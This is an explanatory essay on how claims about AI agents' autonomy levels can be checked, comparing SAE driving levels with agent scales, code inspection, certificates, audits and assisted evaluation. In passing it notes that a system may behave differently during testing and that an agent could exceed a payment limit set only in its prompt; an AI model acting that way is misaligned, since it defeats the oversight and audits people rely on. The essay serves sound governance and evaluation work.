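# Verifying how autonomous an AI system is, and whether one standard can serve every sector

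## What an autonomy level claims and how the claim can be wrong

An autonomy level is a grade for how a task is divided between an automated system and the people around it. Carmakers use such grades for systems that steer and brake. Researchers and companies have begun to apply them to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to act through tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Buyers read the grade as a promise about how much attention the system will need, and some legislatures have based legal definitions on it.

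The best-known scale grades driving systems from 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, first issued it in 2014 and revised it in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for software agents, based on what the user still has to do. Both scales depend on a few terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

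### Autonomy, capability, agency and authority

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the case against the shop's refund policy and, if the customer qualifies, sends the money.

An AI system's autonomy is the extent to which it operates without human involvement in a stated task and setting. The definition includes the task and setting because the same agent may work alone on lost parcels but need a clerk for disputed ones. Feng and colleagues define autonomy in nearly the same way, as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, but their user may be another AI agent. A refund agent that reports to a supervising AI agent therefore has an involved user in their sense, even though there may be no human involvement.

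Capability is how well the system performs, whether or not anyone lets it act alone. Suppose the refund agent reaches the decision the policy requires in 97 of 100 cases. That figure stays the same whether the shop has a clerk confirm every payment, lets the agent pay sums up to $100 alone, or removes the clerks, but the agent's autonomy differs in each arrangement. This is why Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice developers make and hold that scores on capability benchmarks cannot reveal it.

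They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, using "intention" loosely for machines. In practice, a system's agency depends heavily on which tools it has. Their example of low agency with high autonomy is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised. A refund agent that can only issue a $5 voucher, and does so all night with no clerk on shift, is another example.

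Authority is what the system may do without asking. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a case similar to the shop's, in which an agent has authority to execute transactions within predefined limits. A system's tools may allow more than it has authority to do. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent may be able to build a valid order to a stockbroker while its permissions forbid it to place one. The paper also says that instructions in a prompt steer behaviour but don't set an enforceable limit. If a shop writes "never refund more than $100" into the agent's instructions but leaves the payment tool open to any sum, it has declared a limit that nothing enforces.

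In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues, engineers at ExxonMobil, rate an agent on one five-step scale for what it can do and on another for what it may do. The capability rating sets the maximum permission, and risk, reversibility and accountability determine how far below that maximum the agent works. The engineers deliberately gave a data-engineering agent at their company less permission than its capability rating allowed, and they expect most real applications to stay on the lowest three steps of the permission scale. Under *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, being fit to work alone in a warehouse does not give a robot permission to work alone in a care home.

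A permission document is therefore weak evidence of autonomy, though it is good evidence of authority. The refund agent, authorized to refund up to $100, might still send every case above $20 to a clerk, or it might exceed its limit through the open payment tool.

Some writers define "autonomous" much more strictly. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an agent is autonomous only when nobody retains authority over its behaviour, so a refund agent that ran for a year without help would still count as delegated, because the shop can overrule it. SAE International avoids the word, partly because even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands and do not govern themselves. These usages are coherent, but they make almost every commercial claim of autonomy false and leave nothing to grade. A scale needs a property that comes in degrees, such as human involvement. *Risks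 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the word in this graded way, where low autonomy means frequent pauses for approval.

### Operating domain, fallback and intervention

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work and for which its maker claims the level. For a driving system, it covers road types, weather, speed, time of day and geography. For the refund agent, it might cover messages in English that ask for refunds below $200 on the shop's own orders within 60 days of purchase.

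A buyer can infer little about technical difficulty from an autonomy level without knowing the domain in which the system operates. SAE International points out that driverless airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much more technically demanding.

Fallback is who or what takes over when the system fails or leaves its operating domain. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions, because a system that can do all the driving may still be unable to handle its own failure. A Level 3 car asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person responds. A Level 4 car brings itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over. A car that can do this in most situations but not all remains Level 3. The refund agent's fallback could be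 a clerk with a queue of difficult cases, or a software rule that holds the payment and tells the customer to wait, which is equivalent to the car's safe stop.

An intervention is any human act that changes, approves, corrects or completes the system's work. The definition is deliberately broad and includes a clerk clicking "confirm", a supervisor reversing a payment the next morning and a contractor typing in an order number that the software could not read.

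### Two scales

The table gives the driving levels and the user roles in outline.

| Level | SAE driving level | Who does what in driving | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver does everything | (none) | (none) |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System steers or controls speed; driver does the rest and is the fallback; limited domain | Operator | Plans and directs; agent helps on request |
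| 2 | Partial driving automation | System steers and controls speed; driver watches the road and is the fallback; limited domain | Collaborator | Shares planning and work; can take over at any time |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System drives; a person who is ready to take over is the fallback; limited domain | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences; agent plans and executes |
| 4 | High driving automation | System drives and performs the fallback; limited domain | Approver | Resolves blockers; signs off on consequential actions |
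| 5 | Full driving automation | System drives and performs the fallback wherever a typical driver could drive | Observer | Watches logs; has only an emergency off-switch |

The levels in each row share a number and little else. At Level 3 on the driving scale, a person must be able to take the wheel, whereas a consultant at Level 3 on the other scale may have no way to take control and can only send the agent messages. The top levels differ even more. SAE's Level 5 depends on the conditions a vehicle can drive in, so the airport shuttle can never reach it on its closed track, however well it runs. Feng and colleagues place an agent at Level 5 if users can't intervene except by switching it off, even if its task is tiny, so the voucher agent would qualify. Buyers can therefore learn very little from a seller's claim of "Level 5" unless the seller names the scale.

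On the driving scale, the maker assigns the level, which applies to a feature in use. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance and Level 4 valet parking. Similarly, the shop's staff could be observers for refunds under $20 and approvers for larger ones, so a single grade for the refund product would be misleading.

Neither scale measures quality. SAE International states that its levels imply no judgment of performance or merit, and Feng and colleagues say that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent. A refund agent that nobody can interrupt except by switching it off would be at the highest level of their scale even if it regularly paid the wrong people.

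### Who makes the claim, and which way it errs

The maker usually makes the first claim about a system's autonomy, because the maker knows the design. Sellers repeat the claim and may exaggerate it. *VET Your Agent* (2025) objects that marketplaces offer "autonomous" agents when customers cannot check whether those agents are independent of the company hosting them. The claim can also come from the system. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (2026) describes voice assistants in automated cars that talk to passengers about the driving system but are not part of it, and so can misdescribe it. The refund agent has the same weakness. If a customer asks whether a person will look at the case, the reply comes from a language model that may have no information about how the shop routes its cases.

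Outsiders often have little evidence for checking such statements. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public material and correspondence with developers. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four agents. They ran no tests, so the index measures disclosure, not whether the disclosed claims are true.

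Companies have a motive to overstate a system's autonomy level, because a high level attracts buyers and investors. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) compares this practice with greenwashing, in which companies also profit from technical claims that outsiders struggle to verify. Overstatement also misleads users about their own part in the work. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

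A maker can also benefit from a low grade. SAE International notes that some state laws define "autonomous" to mean roughly Level 3 and above, so a maker who labels a feature Level 2 may not be subject to such a law or any duties it imposes. This gives makers a motive to understate the level, but it is not evidence that any particular maker has done so.

An autonomy level can understate how autonomous an agent is without anyone intending it to. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, where users stop reading what they approve. If a clerk confirms 400 refunds an hour, the shop can truthfully report that a person approves each one, even though the agent is in effect deciding alone. They also observe that an agent that earns money after one simple approval poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval, although the two are on different levels.

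### Making the claim testable

If a shop claims "Our refund agent is fully autonomous", no test can prove it wrong, because the shop can say that any failure fell outside what "fully" meant. A testable claim states the task, the operating domain, the permitted interventions, the success rate and the period. For example, the shop might claim that its agent decides refund requests and pays those it grants, for messages in English about orders under $200 placed in the last 60 days. Clerks handle the cases the agent passes on, at most 5 in 100, and no one else acts on a request before or after payment. At least 98 of every 100 decisions match the shop's written policy. These conditions hold for every request received from 1 March to 31 May.

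SAE International supplies two of the parts. Its "usage specification" pairs a level with an operating domain, and it defines the driving task in detail, including signalling and planning manoeuvres but not choosing a destination. The refund claim needs a similar boundary. If a clerk sorts the messages before the agent sees them, the reader should know whether sorting is part of the task.

Sellers and critics most often misunderstand each other over which human interventions an autonomy level permits. In a discussion of security software, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) argues that a system that requires human clicks can reach at most Level 3 on the paper's scale, and that a system is not Level 5 if a person can veto any of its actions, even if the review comes later. Feng and colleagues would let an observer read logs and press an off-switch at Level 5 of their scale. Both positions are defensible,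 and no test can show which is right. If a claim lists the permitted interventions, an assessor doesn't have to choose between them, because any other intervention counts as a breach.

The success rate means little without that list. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive, and the agent passes the 300 hardest to clerks and decides 690 of the other 700 correctly. Its success rate is 98.6% on the cases it kept, but it finished only 69% of all the work correctly without people. Both figures are correct, and a seller will quote the higher one. A higher claimed rate also takes more testing to verify. If requests are independent and resemble future ones, an assessor who sees no errors needs 149 correct decisions in a row to rule out, at 95% confidence, a true rate below 98%, because 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. A claim of 99.9% requires 2,995 correct decisions in a row, and a ten-minute demonstration is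 too short to support either claim.

The period matters because the system changes. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that name the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A change in any of these can void the certificate. If the shop replaces the model on 10 April, its spring figures will combine results from two different agents.

### Evidence, and the question of transfer

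Four kinds of evidence bear on a claim stated this way. Design evidence comes from the system's code, settings and documents, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes gathering it by inspecting code. Outside tests measure how well the system does set tasks, or how much help it needs to reach a given success rate. Records of training and use show what the system learned from, what it did and when people stepped in; *ARC*, for instance, requires more supervised hours and lower intervention rates for each higher level. Novelty probes make the task or surroundings unfamiliar to the system to test whether it stays independent.

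One open question is how far these kinds of evidence, alone or together, can verify a claim. Hidden human labour has already made some public claims false, and a system may behave differently during testing.

The other question is whether a standard transfers, so that a level or test result means the same thing outside the sector it was made in. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds no standardised way to classify or measure the autonomy of AI agents and adapts the driving scale to fill the gap. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) finds that definitions of autonomy exist mainly for particular uses in heavily standardised settings, such as factories, air travel, highways and railways, which is a reason for caution. Several sectors have drawn up their own scales. Driving has an agreed list of subtasks, a road code, and a stopped car as a safe state that almost everyone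 recognises. In refund work, managers bend the policy for good customers, and holding a payment is safe for the shop but possibly not for a customer who needs the money. "Level 4" can mean the same thing in both sectors only to the extent that the driving scale doesn't depend on those features of driving.

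## Checking the design

Some engineers and researchers hold that a system's autonomy level is determined by its design. An assessor who agrees will read the system's specifications, settings and code, because these define which jobs the makers assigned to the machine and which to people. Watching the system shows only how that division worked during the observation.

### Why the maker assigns the driving level

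The driving scale is based on this view. In the 2021 edition of its standard, SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and express what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. The September 2026 edition describes the levels in plainer words but still defines each role by the design, not by anyone's actual performance. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

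According to SAE International, nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify a feature's level. A Level 3 feature may stop the car safely by itself wherever there is a clear shoulder, but need a person everywhere else. An assessor who watches 500 safe stops on roads with shoulders can't tell it from a Level 4 feature. The engineers who wrote the fallback software can, because they know whether they programmed a response for roads without a shoulder.

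Observation can also make a level look too low. When a company tests a prototype Level 4 feature on public roads, a test driver supervises it and sometimes takes the wheel, so the car looks like Level 2. SAE International calls that classification incorrect, because the level depends on the production design. By the same reasoning, a Level 5 feature doesn't drop to Level 4 when it encounters one road it can't handle, and a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over.

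Another argument for basing levels on a system's design is that a driver needs to know before the trip whether she must watch the road. She couldn't know this if the level changed with every lapse by her or the car.

A maker still cannot claim any level it likes. SAE International gives the example of a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, which makes it Level 3 rather than Level 4. The maker knows the level best but can misreport it, and an inspector can refute a Level 4 claim by finding a single path in the design that ends with a request to a person.

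The inspector does depend heavily on the maker for evidence. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research consortium whose work SAE International drew on, devised a method for sorting features into levels. Its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* notes that correct classification requires the manufacturer's description of how to use the feature properly. Federal guidance in 2016 also relied on manufacturers, making them responsible for determining their systems' levels, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, would review each level and advise the manufacturer if it disagreed. The Department of Transportation has since replaced its policy statements going back to 2016 with a national strategy, as Mondaq's *The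 Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) explains. Like that guidance, the strategy creates no binding duties, and the oversight it describes consists largely of defect investigations, recalls and crash reports, which apply once vehicles are on the road.

### Reading the code

Inspectors can sometimes check a software agent without relying on its developer's account, because many developers publish their code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Peter Cihon of GitHub, Merlin Stein of the University of Oxford and three colleagues tried to rate agents from their code alone, without running them. They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models. Developers using it write code that routes messages between the model, its tools, the user and any other agents.

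The researchers chose five attributes. Two concern impact (the overall consequences of what a system can do) and three concern oversight (how people monitor and direct it). Each attribute has three grades. The last column shows how much the raters agreed.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Runs any code | 0.30 |
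| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | Runs in a container, so cannot directly alter its host machine | Reaches both the internet and the host machine | 0.60 |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of rounds | Flexible, with no limit | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults a person | Consults a person on when to stop | Never consults a person | 0.65 |
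| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0.47 |

Most grades come from a few settings. For example, AutoGen's human input parameter can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never", which correspond to the three grades in the fourth row. A rater also checks whether the developer has switched off code execution, whether the agent runs in a container (a sealed-off software environment), whether automatic replies are capped, and whether any of the code writes logs.

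Three researchers scored ten applications and then settled on consensus grades. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code, and seven could reach both the internet and the machine they ran on. Seven never consult a person, which is the highest autonomy grade for human involvement, and all ten keep logs. Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, though one project, Composio, consistently overrode them to run code outside the protective container. If this pattern holds more widely, an inspector could learn a good deal about many applications by reading the default settings of the framework they are built on.

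The agreement figures are Fleiss' kappa, which measures how often several raters choose the same grade, corrected for chance agreement. If P is the share of rater pairs that agree and C is the share that would agree by chance, kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all attributes the study reports 0.64, so the raters achieved 64% of the agreement possible beyond chance. Researchers conventionally call this level of agreement "substantial", though actions, observability and environment individually fell below the threshold for that label.

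The low kappa for actions needs careful reading, because kappa falls when nearly every case belongs to the same grade. Eight applications received the highest consensus grade for actions and two received the middle one. If the individual raters spread their grades in the same way, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they actually agreed on about 78%. For orchestration, where the consensus grades split two, five and three, the same calculation gives chance agreement of 38% and actual agreement of about 80%. On that assumption, the raters agreed almost equally often on both attributes. The low kappa for actions shows that ten similar applications gave the raters little opportunity to demonstrate that they could tell the grades apart.

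Developers can add their own tools or a second framework, so raters couldn't tell what an agent can do from AutoGen's code execution setting alone. Raters also struggled to distinguish logs that help developers find bugs from information that tells users what the agent is doing.

Three raters can agree on a grade and still be wrong. The paper describes two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in the same terms. Each has one sub-agent that waits for a person, while the sub-agents that execute the work do not. The scoring rules put mixed arrangements like these in the middle grade. Yet the consensus grade for human involvement is "higher" for Dream Team and "lower" for GraphRAG, so the raters must have used some judgment that is not in the written rules.

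### The refund agent under inspection

Suppose the online shop built its refund agent on AutoGen. The developer switched off code execution and gave the agent tools to look up an order, send a payment and pass a case to a clerk, so it gets the middle grade for actions. The agent runs in a container and has no web browser, so it gets the lowest grade for environment. Orchestration gets the middle grade because the agent can send at most ten automatic replies per request. The human-input setting is "never", which gets the highest grade. The software logs every tool call for the developers but shows the clerks nothing, so observability gets the middle grade.

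The inspector now has five grades but no overall level, because the method has no rule for combining them. Its designers leave how the attributes depend on one another for later work.

Two of the grades would surprise the shop. The agent gets the lowest grade for environment even though it sends money out of the business, because it reaches the payment service through a tool and not through a browser. The researchers found the same problem in applications whose calls to other systems gave them wider access than their settings suggested. The agent also gets the highest grade for human involvement even though it hands difficult cases to clerks, because the grade depends on whether AutoGen is set to pause for a person, and AutoGen doesn't pause when the agent adds a case to a clerk's queue. Changing the setting to "always" would give the agent the lowest grade, but AutoGen also lets a developer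 add an automatic reply so that the agent carries on after a delay if nobody answers. The agent would then still be rated as closely supervised even if no clerk ever responded.

Inspection works much better for checking limits. If the shop claims that the agent can't refund more than $100, the inspector opens the payment tool and checks whether it rejects larger sums. An outside tester could send thousands of ordinary requests to an agent whose payment tool has no limit and never see it overpay. Inspection also costs little and cannot cause a wrong payment, because the agent never runs. The inspector can do it before launch and repeat it for every version.

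Reading the code can confirm only part of the shop's claim. It can show whether the agent turns away orders over $200 or older than 60 days, and whether there is a route to a clerk. It cannot show that clerks receive at most 5 cases in 100, that 98 of every 100 decisions match the policy, or that no one reverses payments the next morning on the payment company's own website.

### Autonomy cases and certificates

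Feng and colleagues share the premise that autonomy is a design decision, and they illustrate it with a thought experiment. They describe how one agent would handle the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, at each of their five levels. The agent's model, tools and computer stay the same, and only the rules for involving the user change. At Level 2 the user edits the agent's plan and does some of the tasks, while at Level 5 the agent delivers the finished report without asking anything.

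They propose checking more than the code. Developers would give an independent body a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing, and a document called an autonomy case. The idea comes from the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given setting. A safety case states what the developer must show, gives the arguments and evidence for it, and specifies the conditions in which it holds. An autonomy case does the same for the claim that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher.

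The independent body then runs its own private tests. If the agent meets the objectives in the case, the body issues a certificate for that level, and the developer stores it with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it. If not, the developer must revise the agent or the case. Feng and colleagues suggest that government institutes, non-profit organizations or companies could do this work, and compare it to how the internet company Cloudflare issues certificates to websites.

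The shop might apply for a Level 4 certificate for its refund agent, where the user approves consequential actions. In its case, the shop would claim that the agent never sends more than $100 without a clerk's approval when using the shop's own payment system for its own customers. The evidence could include logs of trial runs and the code of the payment tool, which refuses larger sums until a clerk confirms. The assessor would try to get a larger payment through without approval.

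The certificate sets a maximum level of autonomy because its purpose is to control risk. Developers and outside assessors want to know how little supervision an agent might act under. An agent with a Level 4 certificate may work at Level 2 for a cautious customer, but it should not work at Level 5.

A claim of "no higher" is difficult to prove by testing, for the reason SAE International gave for assigning levels. An agent that asked for approval in 1,000 trials may not ask in the next one. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably recognize which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Design evidence is strongest here, because a payment tool that cannot pay without a clerk's confirmation keeps its limit even if the model misjudges the case. If the limit is only an instruction to the model, the assessor has to rely on trials.

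Certifying an agent's maximum level of autonomy also doesn't address the buyer's usual worry, which is whether the agent will need constant help. A shop might pay for an agent described as "fully autonomous" and find that it stops at every second request. That agent could still hold a valid Level 4 certificate, since it never exceeds that level. Addressing the buyer's worry requires what Feng and colleagues call an assisted evaluation, a test of how little help the agent needs.

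Feng and colleagues give two examples of changes that could void a certificate. An agent might gain a tool for altering a database, which gives it new occasions to ask for approval, or it might move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, where it may have new tasks to divide with its user. The developer would then repeat the procedure, more quickly if the change is small.

All of this is a proposal, but China has adopted a comparable procedure for cars. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026), a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under it, an outsider assesses the company, reviews its safety case and then runs confirmatory tests. However, the procedure assesses whether a system drives at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, while an autonomy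 certificate would state how much the system does alone.

### What the design leaves open

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a low-effort first check but object that it misses the interaction between user and agent, which determines the user's actual role. The code-inspection team largely concedes this. They ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and answer that it may depend on which actions need approval.

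The gap involves more than how often people approve actions. Two shops could run identical copies of the refund agent, with a clerk at one reading every log entry and correcting payments the same day, while nobody at the other opens the logs. An inspector would give both agents the same grades. Supporters of the design view can reply that both copies have the same level, just as a car's level doesn't change when its driver falls asleep. That reply is consistent, but it means the level describes the arrangement the maker intended rather than the one a customer will find. If autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement, the two agents differ in autonomy.

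Agents built on language models pose a further problem that the driving standard did not have to address in 2021. When engineers write a rule that hands control to the driver at a given speed, anyone who can read the code can find it. In the refund agent, the model decides whether a case is doubtful enough to send to a clerk, and the shop's code doesn't contain that decision. The inspector can see that the agent is able to send cases to a clerk, but not how often it will.

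The method also leaves out fallback, which its designers say may need other measures because it depends on the model or on conditions while the agent runs. This is a serious omission for translating code grades into something like the driving levels, where fallback separates Level 3 from Level 4.

A more basic objection is that impact may not be part of autonomy. An agent that can run any code on an unprotected machine, but waits for a person before every step, can do great damage and has very little autonomy. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent works all day unsupervised, so it has high autonomy but can do little damage. The code-inspection team included impact to inform regulation, and they interpreted existing definitions and scales as ways to grade systems by possible consequences as well as oversight. But the driving scale doesn't rate a car as more automated because a crash would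 do more harm. It does consider the environment, but in terms of where a system can cope, whereas the code grades consider what an agent can reach.

Observability is doubtful as a measure of autonomy for a similar reason, because logging an agent's actions involves a person only if someone reads the log. Only orchestration and human involvement bear directly on how far the agent runs without people, and the raters also agreed most on these two attributes, at 0.67 and 0.65. An assessor could use those two grades to judge autonomy and the others to judge risk.

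### Declared and advertised levels: Tesla in California

An inspector who confirms the level a maker declares to regulators can still miss that the maker suggests a different level to customers. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, brought a case accusing Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and with website text describing trips on which the person in the driver's seat would have to do nothing. Tesla classed the features as Level 2, which requires the driver to watch the road throughout.

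In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days, but the department delayed the penalty to give Tesla time to stop using the name "Autopilot". Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of its other feature. In February 2026 the department said Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and announced that it would not suspend the licences.

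The dispute was over the names and the advertising, and the Level 2 classification was part of the department's case. Reading the software would have confirmed that classification without revealing the problem. To find it, an assessor had to compare the declared level with what an ordinary buyer would understand from the name. SAE International had already advised against the term "self-driving" in its 2021 edition, because people use it variously for cars with no driver present, cars in which no user is doing the driving, and cars in which the system does any part of the driving.

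SAE International has since made its labels harder to misread. In 2021 it called Level 2 "Partial Driving Automation". The September 2026 edition of its standard describes the level as driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary". But carmakers adopt the standard voluntarily, so a company can still give a Level 2 feature a name that suggests more automation, unless an advertising law like California's prevents it.

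## Testing the system from outside

Other researchers define a system's autonomy level by what it does under test. An assessor using this approach gives the system tasks from its operating domain, records how much it completes and how much help people have to give, and grades it on that record, regardless of what its maker intended.

Driving examiners already test people from outside. They watch a learner drive and don't need to know how she learned. The case for this kind of testing is even stronger for agents built on language models, because their code doesn't show how often they will hand work to a person. An assessor can send 500 complaints to a shop's refund agent and count how many it passes to a clerk. Testing also requires less trust in the maker. If a seller promises an agent that works alone and it stops at every second request, a customer can see that the claim is false without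 reading any documents. Assessors can also use one set of tasks to compare agents that different companies built in quite different ways.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the complexity of the hardest task it can complete from start to finish, without help, at or above a chosen success rate. Complexity is the number of steps in the task, where each step is a group of clicks and keystrokes with a shared goal, such as adjusting the fonts in a slide deck. Suppose a buyer wants 80% success, and an agent succeeds on 90% of three-step tasks, 82% of five-step tasks and 60% of seven-step tasks. Its autonomy is five steps, so the buyer should split longer jobs into smaller pieces before handing them over.

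A weakness of the formula is that it uses the highest complexity at which the agent passes, even if the agent fails at a lower one. Such failures could well happen, since the same study found that agents struggled to retrieve information and coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks.

SAE International's objection that no set of tests can conclusively establish a system's level still applies. Supporters of testing can reply that they don't need certainty, because a test result, unlike a maker's statement of intent, comes with a margin of error. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the system the tester can access and how many runs they can do.

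### What each grade of access supports

Researchers who audit AI models classify a tester's access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a black-box tester can only send inputs and read outputs. A grey-box tester also sees some of the model's internal workings, and a white-box tester sees all of them and can retrain the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access differently. Its grey-box investigator has the prompts, the logs and the record of tool calls, but not the model itself.

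The forensic definition is more useful for autonomy claims. The refund agent hands cases to clerks through its harness, the software around the model, so each handover appears in the record of tool calls but not in the model's internal numbers. The table applies the grades to the shop's claim.

| Access | What the tester has | What the tester can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product as customers use it | Whether the agent stops or asks for help in the cases tried | Whether a person helped out of sight; whether the version changed between tests |
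| Private deployment | A working copy of one version, with invented customers and orders | How often the agent succeeds on a fixed set of requests, with and without help | Why a run failed; whether the shop uses the same version |
| Logs and settings | Prompts, permissions, tool calls, handovers | Where each run stopped, and which steps a person approved | Whether the records are complete |
| Model internals | The model's learned numbers and its activity while it works | Whether the model can do more than it showed | How the shop's staff will use the agent |

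A tester at the public interface also has practical problems. She would have to buy 300 things to ask the shop for 300 refunds. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on how fast outsiders may query a product can keep them from collecting enough results to reach statistical significance.

A private deployment removes these obstacles, and Feng and colleagues propose that developers give one to the body that issues autonomy certificates. The tester can send the same 300 requests twice, once with a clerk's help and once without, and nobody loses money. She still has to trust the shop's claim that its customers deal with the same version.

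Audits can narrow that gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. For limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks working through the model's interface and largely trust the company's statements. Moderate assurance takes months. The auditors read internal records, interview staff, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and compare statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They can catch a company that published only its favourable results, but they still assume it isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the two higher levels, which address deliberate deception, were not yet feasible.

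Both proposals address dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but their reasoning also applies to autonomy. A certificate based on a private copy and the developer's own autonomy case would provide something close to limited assurance. Access to model internals matters most for certifying a maximum level of autonomy, because white-box methods can uncover abilities that question-and-answer testing misses. A buyer who only wants to know how often the agent will interrupt a clerk gains little from that access.

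Deeper access can also leave the public more dependent on the evaluator's judgement. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. METR saw internal test scores and data on training, and interviewed staff. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted from the public report most of the reasoning behind a central estimate, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely much more on its judgement than would be ideal.

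### Assisted evaluation, step by step

Most tests of agents measure capability while the agent works alone. Feng and colleagues instead propose an assisted evaluation, which looks for the least help an agent needs from a user to reach a set success rate. The assessor first chooses this threshold, T. A standby user, either a person or another AI agent, is available while the agent works.

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it is Level 5.
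2. If it falls short, the agent tries again while the user does what a Level 4 user does, mainly approving or rejecting proposed actions. The user logs every involvement.
3. If it still falls short, the user also does what a Level 3 user does, such as answering questions and giving feedback. Each further round adds more involvement until the agent reaches T.
4. The assessor reads the log of the successful round and assigns the level whose description fits it.

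In this invented example, a seller claims Level 4 for the refund agent and the assessor sets T at 80%. Unaided, the agent handles 62% of the test requests correctly, so it is not Level 5. With a clerk approving or rejecting each payment, it reaches 71%, which is too low for Level 4. When the clerk also answers questions about the refund policy, it reaches 84%, so the agent is Level 3, not Level 4 as the seller claimed.

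To save resources, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the assessor expects instead of running every round. An assessor who started with approvals, at Level 4, would need only two rounds, because the agent fails at that level and passes at Level 3. If the agent had passed at Level 4, the assessor would have run another round with less help to check whether it qualified for Level 5.

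The verdict depends heavily on T, as the table shows for the same three scores.

| Threshold T | Least help that reaches it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | None | 5 |
| Above 62%, up to 71% | Approvals | 4 |
| Above 71%, up to 84% | Consultation | 3 |
| Above 84% | Shared work or direct control | 2 or 1 |

Feng and colleagues leave the choice of the success-rate threshold, T, open, so the level their procedure assigns depends on the threshold chosen. A seller who wanted Level 4 could propose 70% and get that level honestly, while a shop that insisted on 98%, as in the testable claim set out earlier, would find the same agent to be at best Level 2. A certificate that omits the threshold therefore gives very little information.

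The standby user also affects the level. An experienced clerk's answers will raise the score more than a new clerk's, so a seller who supplies the standby user can influence the result. An AI standby user costs less and gives more repeatable answers, but if it runs on the same model as the agent, it may approve the agent's mistakes. At the bottom of the scale, where the user does most of the work, an agent that contributes nothing would still be rated Level 1, because a competent clerk can process refunds without it.

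### Not able or not allowed

Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation also conflicts with their definition of autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. They say that a fairly weak agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks, yet the evaluation lowers the grade of any agent that makes too many mistakes.

Suppose a shop designs its refund agent never to consult anyone, and the agent decides 62% of cases correctly. The agent fits the definition of Level 5 because users have no part in its work, but under assisted evaluation with T at 80%, it cannot be Level 5 because it misses the threshold when it works alone. Lassiter and Bent note that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Assisted evaluation adds the user's involvement but still uses a capability score to decide when to stop.

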